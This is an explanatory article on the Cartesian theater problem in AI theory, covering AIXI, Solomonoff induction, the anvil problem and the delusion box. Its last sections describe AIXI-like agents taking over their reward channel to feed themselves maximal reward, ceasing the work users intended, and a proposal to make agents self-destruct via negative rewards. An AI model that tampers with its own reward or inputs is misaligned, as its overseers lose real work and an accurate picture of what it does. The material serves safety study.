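# The Cartesian theater problem in AI agent design

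## Two ways an agent can explain what its camera shows

The Cartesian theater problem concerns artificial agents, which are programs or machines that take in data, form expectations and choose actions. Any such agent needs to explain where its data come from, and it can do so in two ways. Under a projector hypothesis, the world is outside the agent and affects it only by sending it sensory data, much as a projector throws a film onto a screen. Under an embedded hypothesis, the agent's sensors, memory and reasoning are parts of the world and obey the same laws as the rest of it. The problem arises for agents that can form only projector hypotheses, whatever they learn. Such agents are called Cartesian, after René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who divided the mind from the physical world.

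The problem matters because people have proposed building on such agents. Critics regard the best-known mathematical definition of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, as Cartesian, along with Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside it. The image of the projector goes back at least to Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a mock dialogue on the forum LessWrong. In it, a character named Rob B presents the arguments of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and some of Bensinger's own, to Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. In his last speech, Rob B asks for hypotheses that look like whole worlds with the AI's parts inside them, in place of "occult movie projectors transmitting epiphenomenal images into the AI's Cartesian theater". ("Epiphenomenal" images are ones that have no effects of their own in the physical world.) *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, the earlier post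 that opened Bensinger's series, makes the same complaint without the projector. It argues that the leading models of induction do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world.

### The robot and the hammer

A robot in a workshop might have its camera on a mast in the corner, its arm on a bench, and its processor in a thin steel case on the floor. The processor consists of the chips that hold the robot's memory and do its reasoning. Its case is in full view of the camera, one meter below a shelf. A hammer slides off the shelf and falls for a little under half a second, so a camera that takes 30 pictures a second captures it 13 times on the way down. The robot has to predict what comes next from those 13 pictures.

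Suppose the robot uses a projector hypothesis. The source outside can be as detailed as a complete workshop, with gravity, steel, lamps, lenses, and even a case on the floor with chips in it. It is still a projector hypothesis if the workshop affects the robot only through the pictures it produces. Under this hypothesis, picture 14 shows the hammer striking the case and picture 15 shows it bouncing. The hypothesis always predicts another picture and a working robot to receive it.

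The embedded hypothesis can include the same workshop and the same hammer, but one of the objects in the room, the processor, does the predicting. If the hammer cracks a circuit board and cuts the current, the predicting stops, though the camera on its mast might keep taking pictures with nothing left to read them. If a glancing blow ruins only a single memory chip, the robot carries on with part of its knowledge gone and no record of the loss.

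Both hypotheses include the same hammer and the same optics, so they agree on all 13 pictures, and they can agree on every other picture the robot has ever taken. They differ in that only the embedded hypothesis allows the blow to change or end the reasoning that is making the prediction.

Several readers of Bensinger's dialogue thought this underestimated the projector. One, a statistician, pointed out in the comments that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that model entire universes, including universes with no agent in them, and only their predictions are about the agent's inputs. Another described programs in which, after the agent takes a certain action, the simulated world ignores the agent's later commands and hands control to a subroutine that represents its body. If the action damages the body, the rewards drop, so the agent has a reason to avoid it.

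That is a fair point, and it narrows the claim. The workshop robot could learn, on a projector hypothesis, that the arm stops obeying commands once a hammer hits the steel case. That might well be enough to make it keep hammers away from the case. But it would still expect to keep its memory, watch the limp arm afterwards, and draw conclusions from what it saw. Bensinger conceded in his own reply that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis. But it cannot consider every "indexical" hypothesis, meaning every answer to where in the world the agent itself is.

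Adding more sensors doesn't help either. Xia suggests a scanner that sweeps over the agent's own transistors and reports the state of each one as a 0 or a 1. With such a scanner, the workshop robot would learn to predict the readings very well, but it would treat them as just more sensory input. Bensinger answers that a Cartesian agent would still treat each of its future actions as the result of correct updating on its present memories, because its definition computes them that way.

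### Why more pictures do not settle it

Here, a hypothesis is a description of the world specific enough to assign a probability to each thing the agent might observe. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent gives its hypotheses before it has any data. When data arrive, the agent uses a Bayesian update to change these probabilities. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

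Suppose the robot is considering whether vibration from a saw shakes tools off the shelf. It assigns this hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and assigns 0.8 to the hypothesis that the saw has no effect. Then the saw starts, and the hammer falls within a minute. The probability of that happening was 0.8 under the vibration hypothesis and 0.1 under the other. Multiplying each hypothesis's initial probability by the probability it gave to the fall yields 0.16 and 0.08, which rescale to two thirds for the vibration hypothesis and one third for the other.

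The same rule applies to the two accounts of the robot's situation. If the robot starts with 0.7 for the projector hypothesis and 0.3 for the embedded one, and both give the 13 pictures a probability of 0.9, the products are 0.63 and 0.27, which rescale to 0.7 and 0.3. Thirteen million pictures wouldn't change the result either, as long as the two hypotheses gave them the same probabilities. The robot's preference for the projector hypothesis therefore comes entirely from its prior. If the embedded hypothesis starts at zero, it stays there, since zero times anything is zero.

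A Cartesian agent is in that position or a worse one, because the embedded hypothesis is not among the hypotheses it can consider. One commenter on the dialogue objected that plenty of people believe their minds are separate from their bodies and still learn from what happens to others. Another replied that AIXI cannot believe otherwise, while people may be able to.

Hitting the robot with a hammer is a poor way to test the two hypotheses, because the blow would destroy or damage the machinery that has to update on the result. A milder event might not tell them apart either. Suppose hot weather slows the chips, so that the robot gets through less reasoning between pictures and has to skip some. The embedded hypothesis explains this by the effect of heat on chips. A projector hypothesis can also account for it, but only by adding a rule that the film jumps whenever the thermometer on the workshop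 wall reads high. Whether an agent should accept that rule depends on how much its prior penalizes complications.

An agent that can see itself as one machine among others has a safer source of evidence. It can watch a hammer wreck the robot at the next bench, see that the robot stops reasoning, and conclude that a hammer could do the same to it. Bensinger makes the same point about people, who see others die, suffer brain damage or take drugs and draw conclusions about minds like their own. A Cartesian agent could watch the same accident and predict the next one perfectly, but it would have no hypothesis in which the robot is the same kind of thing as itself.

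### A channel, a belief about it, and a fake

None of this is a complaint about sensors, or the old worry that life might be a dream.

Every agent, whether Cartesian or embedded, needs a sensory channel, a fixed route by which data reach the part of it that updates its beliefs. The workshop robot has a cable from the camera to a memory register, and people have optic nerves.

Any physical machine that believes its input channel is the only way the world can affect it is wrong. Heat, dust, power cuts and hammers can all affect the processor without going through the camera cable. Bensinger describes the Cartesian picture as a barrier that lets only sensory bits and action bits through. A robot with this picture of itself can act and see the results through its camera, but it doesn't know that the world could also damage its processor directly.

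Believing that the images are fake is a separate matter. An operator might unplug the camera and feed the robot a recording of a different hammer from another day. A robot that suspected this could still be a good embedded reasoner, because its suspicion would be about a recorder, a cable and an operator, all in the same building as its own chips. A Cartesian robot may trust its camera completely and be right about the hammer's weight, speed and path, but it is wrong about where it is located itself. The theater metaphor is slightly misleading here, because cinemas mostly show fiction, while the film in a projector hypothesis can be a live and accurate broadcast.

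### Dennett's theater and the watcher inside the watcher

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the phrase "Cartesian theater" in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. It refers to a mistaken view of consciousness, in which everything a person perceives comes together at a place in the brain and appears before an inner observer.

Descartes thought the pineal gland was where the soul considers what the eyes see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland*, he believed that the nerves were hollow tubes with fine threads running through them. In his account, a stimulus to the eye tugs the threads, which open small valves in the brain. A wind-like fluid then rushes out and leaves an image on the surface of the gland, and the soul considers that image. He chose this gland because he could find no other part of the brain that did not come in pairs.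 People see one thing with two eyes, so he reasoned that the two impressions must unite somewhere before the soul considers them.

An inner observer cannot explain seeing, because the observer must also see. If I see a hammer because a little man in my head looks at a picture of it, we still have to explain how he sees the picture. If he needs a smaller man in his own head, the same question arises again, without end. If he can see without one, then seeing does not require an inner observer.

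Descartes himself probably did not make this mistake. In his *Dioptrics* of 1637, he warned against explaining perception "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain". On the Stanford Encyclopedia's interpretation, he was trying to avoid this regress. Peter Slezak argues in *Spectator in the Cartesian Theater* (2023) that Descartes did not commit the fallacy.

The stage imagery is also older than Dennett's phrase. In *Descartes' Myth*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the official doctrine, that a person lives through two parallel histories, a public one of the body and a private one of the mind. He mockingly called it the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine. In a sentence that A. J. Ayer quotes in *An honest ghost?* (1970), Ryle denied that a person's mind is "a second theatre of special-status incidents". He thought that to speak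 of someone's mind is to speak of how some of the incidents of that person's one life are ordered. Dennett, who had been Ryle's student, credits him in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* with attacking mistakes that everybody can scoff at once they are pointed out but few manage to avoid.

Dennett was criticizing people who had given up the soul but still assumed a theater in the brain. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne call this position Cartesian materialism. They answer "Nowhere" to the question of where it all comes together, and they argue from facts about timing as well as from the regress. Light travels faster than sound, but the brain takes longer to process sights than sounds, and the two effects cancel for events about ten meters away. That figure comes from how fast people press a button, so it doesn't show when they experience the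 sight or the sound. If signal A reaches one part of the brain before signal B, but B reaches another part before A, the arrival times don't determine which signal the person experienced first.

They also draw on an experiment by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau, who flashed two spots of different colors one after the other, a short distance apart. People see one spot that moves across and abruptly changes color halfway. The brain has no information about the second color until the second flash, so it cannot have produced the midway color change before then. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the order of events on an inner stage is the order of experience.

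Eric Schwitzgebel disputes the argument in *Dennett on Cartesian Theater* (2007). He replies that on Dennett's own view, some region of the brain is big enough to count as the place where everything comes together. The only question left is how big that region is, and he doubts that the answer can support such sweeping conclusions. He adds that events on a real stage have blurry timing too. If an elephant and an acrobat charge on from opposite sides at about the same moment, there may be no exact fact about who entered first.

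The AI problem does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Unlike a brain, the workshop robot may have a single place where its pictures arrive, a register its engineers can point to. There is also no regress, because multiplying and rescaling probabilities does not require a smaller robot inside to look at the pictures. Nor does the problem depend on whether the robot is conscious. Bensinger says in a note to the dialogue that the comparison with dualism is useful even though Solomonoff induction is much simpler than human reasoning and involves nothing like human consciousness.

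The boundary carries over from philosophy to artificial agents, where it lies in the form of the agent's hypotheses. The register is made of silicon, and a falling hammer can hit it. An agent whose hypotheses all end with the arrival of a picture can't express that fact, however many pictures of hammers it collects. Bensinger contrasts two questions an agent might ask. The Cartesian agent asks what sort of universe would specifically send it these data. He wants an agent that asks what sort of universe would, in its ordinary course, happen to contain something like itself with data like these. To ask that, an agent needs bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states correspond to which of its experiences or computations. AIXI instead has a fixed rule that it senses whatever the environment's program prints, and no observation can change that rule.

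## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: an environment that only sends data, 1964–2005

AIXI's fixed rule about what it senses comes from an older theory of prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict the next item in any sequence of data, such as camera pictures, temperatures or chess moves, as long as someone has turned the data into a string of 0s and 1s. His method considers every computer program that could have printed the string so far and gives more weight to shorter programs.

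Calling a program "short" requires choosing a fixed computer to run it on. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine after reading a description of that machine from the input tape. The description is a program, and its length is measured in bits.

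The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 1s has a short program, roughly "print 1 a million times", while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string itself. K can differ between two universal machines, but only by up to a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length can translate from one machine to the other.

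### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose someone fills the input tape by flipping a fair coin for every bit. Any particular program of 10 bits then turns up with a probability of one half multiplied by itself ten times, or $2^{-10}$. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the probability that the machine's output will start with x:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

U is the universal machine, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and x* means any output that starts with x. The sum leaves out programs with unnecessary bits at the end, so that nothing counts twice. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the prior for x followed by a 1, divided by the prior for x alone. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, traces the formula to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and to Occam's razor, which favors the simplest.

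Suppose the workshop robot records a 1 each evening the lamp is on, and its record so far is six 1s. On its machine, a 10-bit program prints 1s forever, and a 13-bit program repeats six 1s and a 0 forever. (Real programs would be longer.) Both fit the data. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. If these were the only two programs, the robot would assign a probability of 8/9 to the lamp being on the seventh evening.

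On the seventh evening the lamp is off. The 10-bit program predicted a 1, so it drops out of the sum permanently, and the 13-bit program now has all the probability the two had shared. This is an ordinary Bayesian update in which each program assigns the data a probability of either 1 or 0.

### The bound on total error

The 13-bit program also limits how often the predictor can be badly wrong. As long as this program keeps printing the true data, it stays in the sum, so the prior for the data so far never falls below $2^{-13}$. Each time the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, that prior at least halves. This can happen at most 13 times, however many evenings the robot watches.

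In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar result for sources that involve chance, such as a lamp that a forgetful caretaker leaves off one evening in ten. Call the true probabilities μ. At step t, let $\xi_t$ be the probability the predictor gives to a 0, and let $\mu_t$ be the true probability of a 0, both given the data up to then. The bound is:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + c$$

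The left side is the expected total of the squared errors over infinitely many steps. On the right, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, and c is a constant. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the expected squared errors must shrink toward zero, so the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones.

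Hutter gives a related bound on mistakes. If a predictor that knew the true probabilities of a 1,000-bit source would make a million mistakes, Solomonoff's method would make at most about 54,000 more, on average.

The result assumes that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities, and that the predictor's own operation doesn't affect the data. Hutter calls an environment passive if the agent's output doesn't influence it. Tomorrow's rain is passive in this sense, because the forecast doesn't change whether it falls. A physical predictor can break the second assumption even without producing any output, because its chips give off heat and its indicator lights may be visible to the camera that supplies its data.

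Putting the predictor inside its environment raises a further difficulty, because no computer can finish calculating the prior. Some programs run for a very long time without printing the next bit, and there is no general way to tell whether they ever will. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when it prints x. Its estimate then rises toward the true value, but there is no way to tell how far it still has to go. Mathematicians call a quantity that a computer can approach from below in this way lower semicomputable.

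Better engineering couldn't remove this limit without losing the guarantee. For any predictor that a computer can run, someone could write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the bit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no program can run it. Its guarantee therefore requires a predictor too powerful for the data source to contain.

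The method still became the standard ideal because it covers every pattern a computer could generate, it needs no adjustment to the subject, and the extra prediction error from starting out ignorant grows only with the length of the pattern's description. Solomonoff later called it a gold standard for induction, which people could use to compare methods that can run on a computer. Hutter thought it fair to say that the method had solved sequence prediction, setting aside the computation required.

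### Alice and Everett

A predictor receives data without affecting it, so to define an agent, Hutter needed a setting in which outputs affect the environment. He used what he calls the cybernetic agent model, which consists of two Turing machines, one for the agent and one for the environment. Each does its calculations on a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write. Two one-way tapes connect the machines. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, which the agent then reads. The percept consists of an observation, such as a picture, and a number, the reward.

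Bensinger named the two machines Alice and Everett. Alice is the agent someone wants to build, and Everett represents everything else that matters to Alice's success. However complicated Everett is, it affects Alice only by sending bits on a tape. It can't rewrite Alice's rules, wipe Alice's work tape or stop Alice in the middle of a calculation. Everett also does nothing while Alice computes, so Alice could spend a billion years on a single update without missing anything.

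Bensinger suggested two changes that would make the model more realistic. Everett could read Alice's bit and then do anything, including writing on Alice's work tape or destroying Alice. Better still, Alice could be part of Everett and run on Everett's rules.

The original model is reasonable for some programs. A chess program that receives moves and returns moves can ignore the rest of the world, as long as nothing interferes with the computer it runs on. Hutter's separation of agent from environment is also common. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents that stand outside their environment "dualistic", and they find the same assumption throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

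### The AIXI equation

Hutter first described AIXI in a 62-page report of March 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and he published a full book on it in 2005. The definition fits on one line, which Demski and Garrabrant write as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

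The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, k is the current cycle, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

The last sum is Solomonoff's prior with actions added. Each q is a program for a possible environment, that is, a possible Everett. The universal machine runs q with the actions as input, and the sum includes q only if it prints exactly the observations and rewards on the right of the equals sign. For the cycles before k, those are the ones the agent received, so any program that got one wrong is excluded, like the 10-bit lamp program. Each remaining program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$.

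The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from the current cycle to the last. Each sum over o and r averages that total across the percepts the agent might receive, using the weights of the programs that print them. Each "max" represents a later choice, when the agent will take the action that looks best given what it has seen by then. The "arg max" selects the current action with the highest expected total. The agent performs this action, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation for the next cycle.

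Suppose the robot has one cycle left and can either sort screws or sweep the floor. Only two programs fit its history. Under a 10-bit program, sorting earns a reward of 1 and sweeping earns nothing. Under a 13-bit program, sorting earns nothing and sweeping earns 10. The 10-bit program has 8 times the weight of the 13-bit program, so sorting scores 8 × 1 = 8 and sweeping scores 1 × 10 = 10. AIXI sweeps, even though it gives the 13-bit program a probability of only one ninth.

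Hutter imagined an agent with a video camera and a lifetime of up to about $2^{32}$ cycles, or four and a half years at 30 pictures a second. It would almost never see exactly the same picture twice, so it couldn't learn by keeping a table of what happened the last time it saw each one.

Once the agent acts, the environment is no longer passive, and the bound on total error no longer protects the agent. Hutter shows this with an agent whose first action takes it either to heaven, where every cycle brings a reward, or to hell, where none ever does. In one possible environment, action 0 leads to heaven and action 1 leads to hell, and in the other the two are reversed. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in before it acts, so whichever action it chooses leads to hell in one of them.

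Another of his examples works like a lock with a single correct code. If describing the code takes 20 bits, any agent might have to try about a million wrong codes. By contrast, when a 20-bit program generates the data, a predictor assigns the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times.

Hutter proved a weaker result for AIXI, that no other policy (a rule for choosing actions from the history so far) does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. He said only that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), that claim still depends on whether the theorems about prediction carry over to agents that act. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter nevertheless described AIXI as apparently the first sound and complete theory of an optimal rational agent "embedded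 in an arbitrary computable but unknown environment".

The word "embedded" there means only that the agent exchanges actions and percepts with an environment it doesn't know, whereas an embedded hypothesis requires the agent to be made of the environment's parts.

### Why every program is a projector

Every program q in the equation takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The condition under the last sum does not represent any other effect that q might have on the agent. For example, q could output an image of a screen with the words "your memory is now blank", but this would not erase the agent's memory.

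The "max" signs have the same effect. The equation has one for every cycle up to m, whatever q prints, so AIXI plans each later step as if an undamaged AIXI will be there to choose. Hutter accepts this description of his agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" whose policy the environment cannot overwrite. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons without suspecting that the game is simulating him.

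AIXI's hypotheses can include the robot's body. A program can simulate the whole workshop in full detail, including the steel case, the chips inside it and the falling hammer, and correctly compute which simulated chips break. It then still has to print percept 14, which might be the view from the mast, a black picture with a reward of 0, or noise.

If the program prints nothing more, it drops out of the sum, because the equation counts only programs that print a percept for every cycle up to m. In all of these cases, the damage to the simulated chips does not disrupt the calculation that is weighing the program. This is the root of the anvil problem, an agent's failure to foresee that destroying its hardware ends its experience and its action.

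### A version that a computer could run

Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI cannot be computed. Hutter therefore designed a computable substitute, AIXItl, which searches only through programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program is a policy that reads the history and returns an action.

Each policy also has to return an estimate of the reward still to come. A bad policy could be chosen simply by returning a huge estimate. To prevent this, AIXItl first checks whether each string of symbols up to a set length is a valid proof. It keeps a policy only if it finds a proof that the policy's estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under AIXI's prior. In every cycle, it then runs each remaining policy for t steps and performs the action with the highest estimate. A policy that runs out of time gets an estimate of 0.

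There are about $2^l$ programs within the length limit, so a cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. If l is 100 bits, about twelve letters of ordinary text, and a computer runs t steps in a microsecond, a single cycle would take about 40 quadrillion years. The initial proof search would normally take even longer.

In exchange, AIXItl does at least as well as any policy within the limits, judged by estimates that are backed by a proof. This comparison leaves out any policy that acts very well but has no short proof that its estimates aren't too high. Hutter acknowledged this gap, though he doubted that very good policies would entirely lack a justification for their choices.

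AIXI is efficient with data, but the theory ignores computing time, as he openly acknowledged. If someone gives AIXI an encrypted message and the public key, it needs very little further evidence to recover the text, because a short program can do so by finding the prime factors of the key. This holds even if the program would run for longer than the age of the universe.

### Why neither agent is among its own hypotheses

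If a second robot also runs AIXI, the first robot can't form a correct hypothesis about it. Each of the first robot's hypotheses is a program, and no program can predict what AIXI will do in every situation, because AIXI's choices depend on a prior that no program can compute. In the technical terms of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an environment containing another AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so the true environment lies outside the class that AIXI considers.

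The same goes for AIXI's own calculation, if a hypothetical machine in the workshop were carrying it out. AIXI could study the machine in a mirror for years and still have no program that reproduces the calculation. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as harder to compute than any environment in its class. Researchers have since used reflective oracles to build versions that avoid this mismatch. A reflective oracle is a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

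AIXItl is computable, but it is too slow to be included in its own search. It needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, and it considers only policies that need at most t. Its code can still be short enough to meet the limit of l bits. By Hutter's theorem, the code's size grows only with the logarithm of the limits on length, time and proofs, so for large l it can be much shorter than l.

Hutter also looked at a bounded agent that directly limits the environments to programs of at most l bits and t steps. The agent needs far more than t steps to weigh them all, so none of these environments can run the agent within t steps.

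The programs AIXItl searches through are policies, though, not descriptions of worlds. Worlds enter only through AIXI's prior, in proofs about the reward a policy can expect. As before, these worlds are programs that take in actions and return percepts. Since AIXItl is computable, one of them could contain a perfect working copy of AIXItl, including its steel case. If a simulated hammer smashed the copy, the program would still return a percept to the AIXItl outside it.

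## Mistakes about death, reward and self-repair, 2011–2016

Bensinger begins his dialogue with three signs that AIXI's design places it outside the world it is learning about. AIXI would predict that its experience will continue whatever happens to its body ("immortalism"), value only its own inputs ("preference solipsism"), and be bad at repairing or improving itself ("lack of self-improvement"). Defenders of AIXI have an answer to each. Their answer about reward is mostly right and their answer about death is partly right, but their answer about self-repair is significantly incomplete.

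### The anvil problem

Suppose someone builds a machine that works roughly like AIXI, gives it an arm, and rewards it for making discoveries. It may well try dropping an anvil on its own processor because it has never done so before. The anvil problem is that the machine wouldn't foresee that this would destroy it.

Xia asks what the machine would expect instead of death, and whether it would expect choirs of angels. Rob B thinks the answer depends on the machine's past, and that death is the only outcome it must rule out. A machine that has always been in a laboratory will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. One that has had trouble with grit on its lens may expect to see more clearly once the camera is gone. One that has studied its own casing might expect to escape it and lift heavier things without a clumsy body to limit it.

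AIXI adds up rewards only through its last cycle, m, and Xia argues that ignoring everything after m is equivalent to being dead. This is wrong because the programmer chooses m in advance, while the anvil can fall on any cycle before it.

A better proposal is to include death in the hypotheses. Xia would let programs print a third symbol, 2, in addition to 0 and 1, and would discard any program that prints anything else after a 2. Alternatively, AIXI could include programs that halt. Either change is easy to define, and a program that stops supplying experiences is a reasonable model of a body that stops having them.

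Rob B replies that such programs would start with too little weight. Suppose the shortest program that fits the workshop robot's history has 1,000 bits and keeps printing pictures after a hammer hits the steel case. Another program prints the same history but halts at the blow, which takes 20 extra bits. The odds against the halting program are $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to one. The robot's past pictures can't improve those odds, since both programs printed all of them. The same applies to a program that switches to an endless null signal, such as a row of 2s.

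Xia's counterexample is that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff predictor should give a good chance to 2 and then 0 forever. Rob B accepts this but doubts that a robot's life ever looks like that. By the time the robot reaches the edge of a cliff, its rewards have fallen and recovered many times, and every run of 0s so far has ended in a 1. He compares the robot to a person who has been burned and cut by a toaster all morning. That person has reason to expect another injury, but little reason to expect the universe to end at the next slice.

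One commenter thought Rob B had the program lengths backwards, arguing that a program that simulates the workshop using general laws of physics already covers what a hammer does to chips. For the robot's reasoning to continue after the chips break, the program would need an exception for one steel case, which would make it longer. Another commenter answered that every program with any weight already singles out that steel case, because it has to match the robot's inputs and actions there. Nobody in the exchange wrote out a program and counted its bits, so the program in which the reasoning continues might be the one with the extra 20 bits.

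The lengths also depend on which universal machine runs the programs. This matters little for prediction in the long run, but an agent that acts may not last that long. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe unlucky choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Hutter had earlier proved this property for AIXI. An engineer could therefore pick a machine on which a program that halts at a hammer blow is short, without losing any special optimality. But the engineer would then be adding the avoidance of hammers by hand, and would have to do the same for heat, acid and power cuts.

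### Reading death into the missing probability

Xia did not need to add anything to the hypotheses because AIXI's prior already includes programs that print percepts for a while and then run forever without printing another. These programs contribute to the probability of the history so far but not to that of any next percept, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a set of probabilities a semimeasure.

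Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

Here ν is the agent's model of its environment, h is the history so far, a is the action it has just taken, and e is a possible next percept. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to a picture of the hammer bouncing, 0.3 to a black picture, and zero to every other percept. The remaining 0.1 is its probability of death. If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because it is only a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action.

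The AIXI equation excludes any program that stops before cycle m, along with any rewards it gave before stopping. Martin and colleagues use a formula that keeps those earlier rewards. They prove that, under this formula, dying has the same value as entering a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although nobody specified that value. Rob B's unqualified claim that AIXI cannot consider death is therefore wrong.

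Because of the hidden 0, adding the same amount to every reward can change whether the robot chooses to die. Normally this changes nothing, because every plan gains or loses the same total, but a plan that ends in death collects fewer rewards and so gains or loses less. Suppose the robot can either sweep the floor for ten cycles at a reward of 0.4 per cycle or lie down under a hydraulic press. Sweeping is worth 4 and the press is worth 0, so it sweeps. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, sweeping earns −0.6 per cycle, or −6 in total, while the press is still worth 0, so the robot chooses the press.

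Martin and colleagues prove this in general for an agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action is worth more than 0, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An AI with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal machine would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

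AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the danger from experience, and all of its experience is of surviving. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that its percepts never end and that they end with probability 1/2 at each step. It then survives ten steps. The probability of surviving that long is 1 under the first hypothesis and $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1/1,024, under the second. Updating on its survival lowers the probability of the second hypothesis from 1/2 to 1/1,025.

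The deadly hypothesis might still be true. One agent in 1,024 survives ten steps in such a world, and it ends up almost certain that it was never in danger. Only its own death could be evidence for the deadly hypothesis over the safe one, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step goes to zero on the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk.

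An embedded reasoner that knew only that it had survived ten steps would correctly update in the same way, so the arithmetic here is not a Cartesian mistake. But an embedded reasoner could also count the wrecked robots on the other benches and treat them as evidence about itself.

AIXI can still consider an action dangerous if it has never tried it. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, after which AIXI receives no more percepts. AIXI learns that it will live forever, but because it never jumps, its survival is no evidence that jumping is safe, and it can go on believing that a jump might kill it.

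This is much better than Rob B's picture of an agent that cannot imagine an end, but it requires AIXI to treat the cliff as a real danger from the start. The theorems don't settle how much weight AIXI gives to programs that stop producing output at a cliff edge or under a hammer, so Rob B's argument about extra bits is still open.

An end to percepts is also a crude model of a hammer blow. Bensinger pointed out in the comments that a halting program is closer to a prediction that everything ends, including AIXI, and doesn't describe a world that goes on without AIXI. If the blow ruins only one memory chip, the percepts keep coming, so there is no missing probability to represent the damage.

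### The delusion box

Preference solipsism means having final preferences only about one's own inputs or states. AIXI fits the definition because it maximizes a sum of numbers that arrive in its percepts. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

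*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) made this worry precise with the delusion box, a device that sits between the world and the agent and rewrites the agent's input. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box to run on the resulting input. The box initially passes everything through unchanged. The workshop robot could program it to replace every reward with a 1, or every picture with a picture of a clean floor.

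Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent, all modeled on AIXI but with different aims. An agent that seeks reward uses the box to set its reward to 1 and leaves it there. If it would earn an average of $\bar r$ per cycle without the box, it starts using the box by the time it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box's existence. For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two thirds.

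A goal-seeking agent is even more willing to cheat. It wants observations that count as reaching the goal, and each step of delay halves their value. Suppose reaching the goal honestly takes 20 steps, and the box can produce the right observation in one. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent uses the box if it thinks the probability that the box will work is above $2^{-19}$, or about one in half a million.

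An agent that seeks to predict its inputs programs the box to produce inputs that are easy to predict. Of the four agents, only the one that seeks knowledge does not use the box constantly. Its score depends on how many possible environments it rules out, and a signal it wrote itself gives it no information about the world behind the box.

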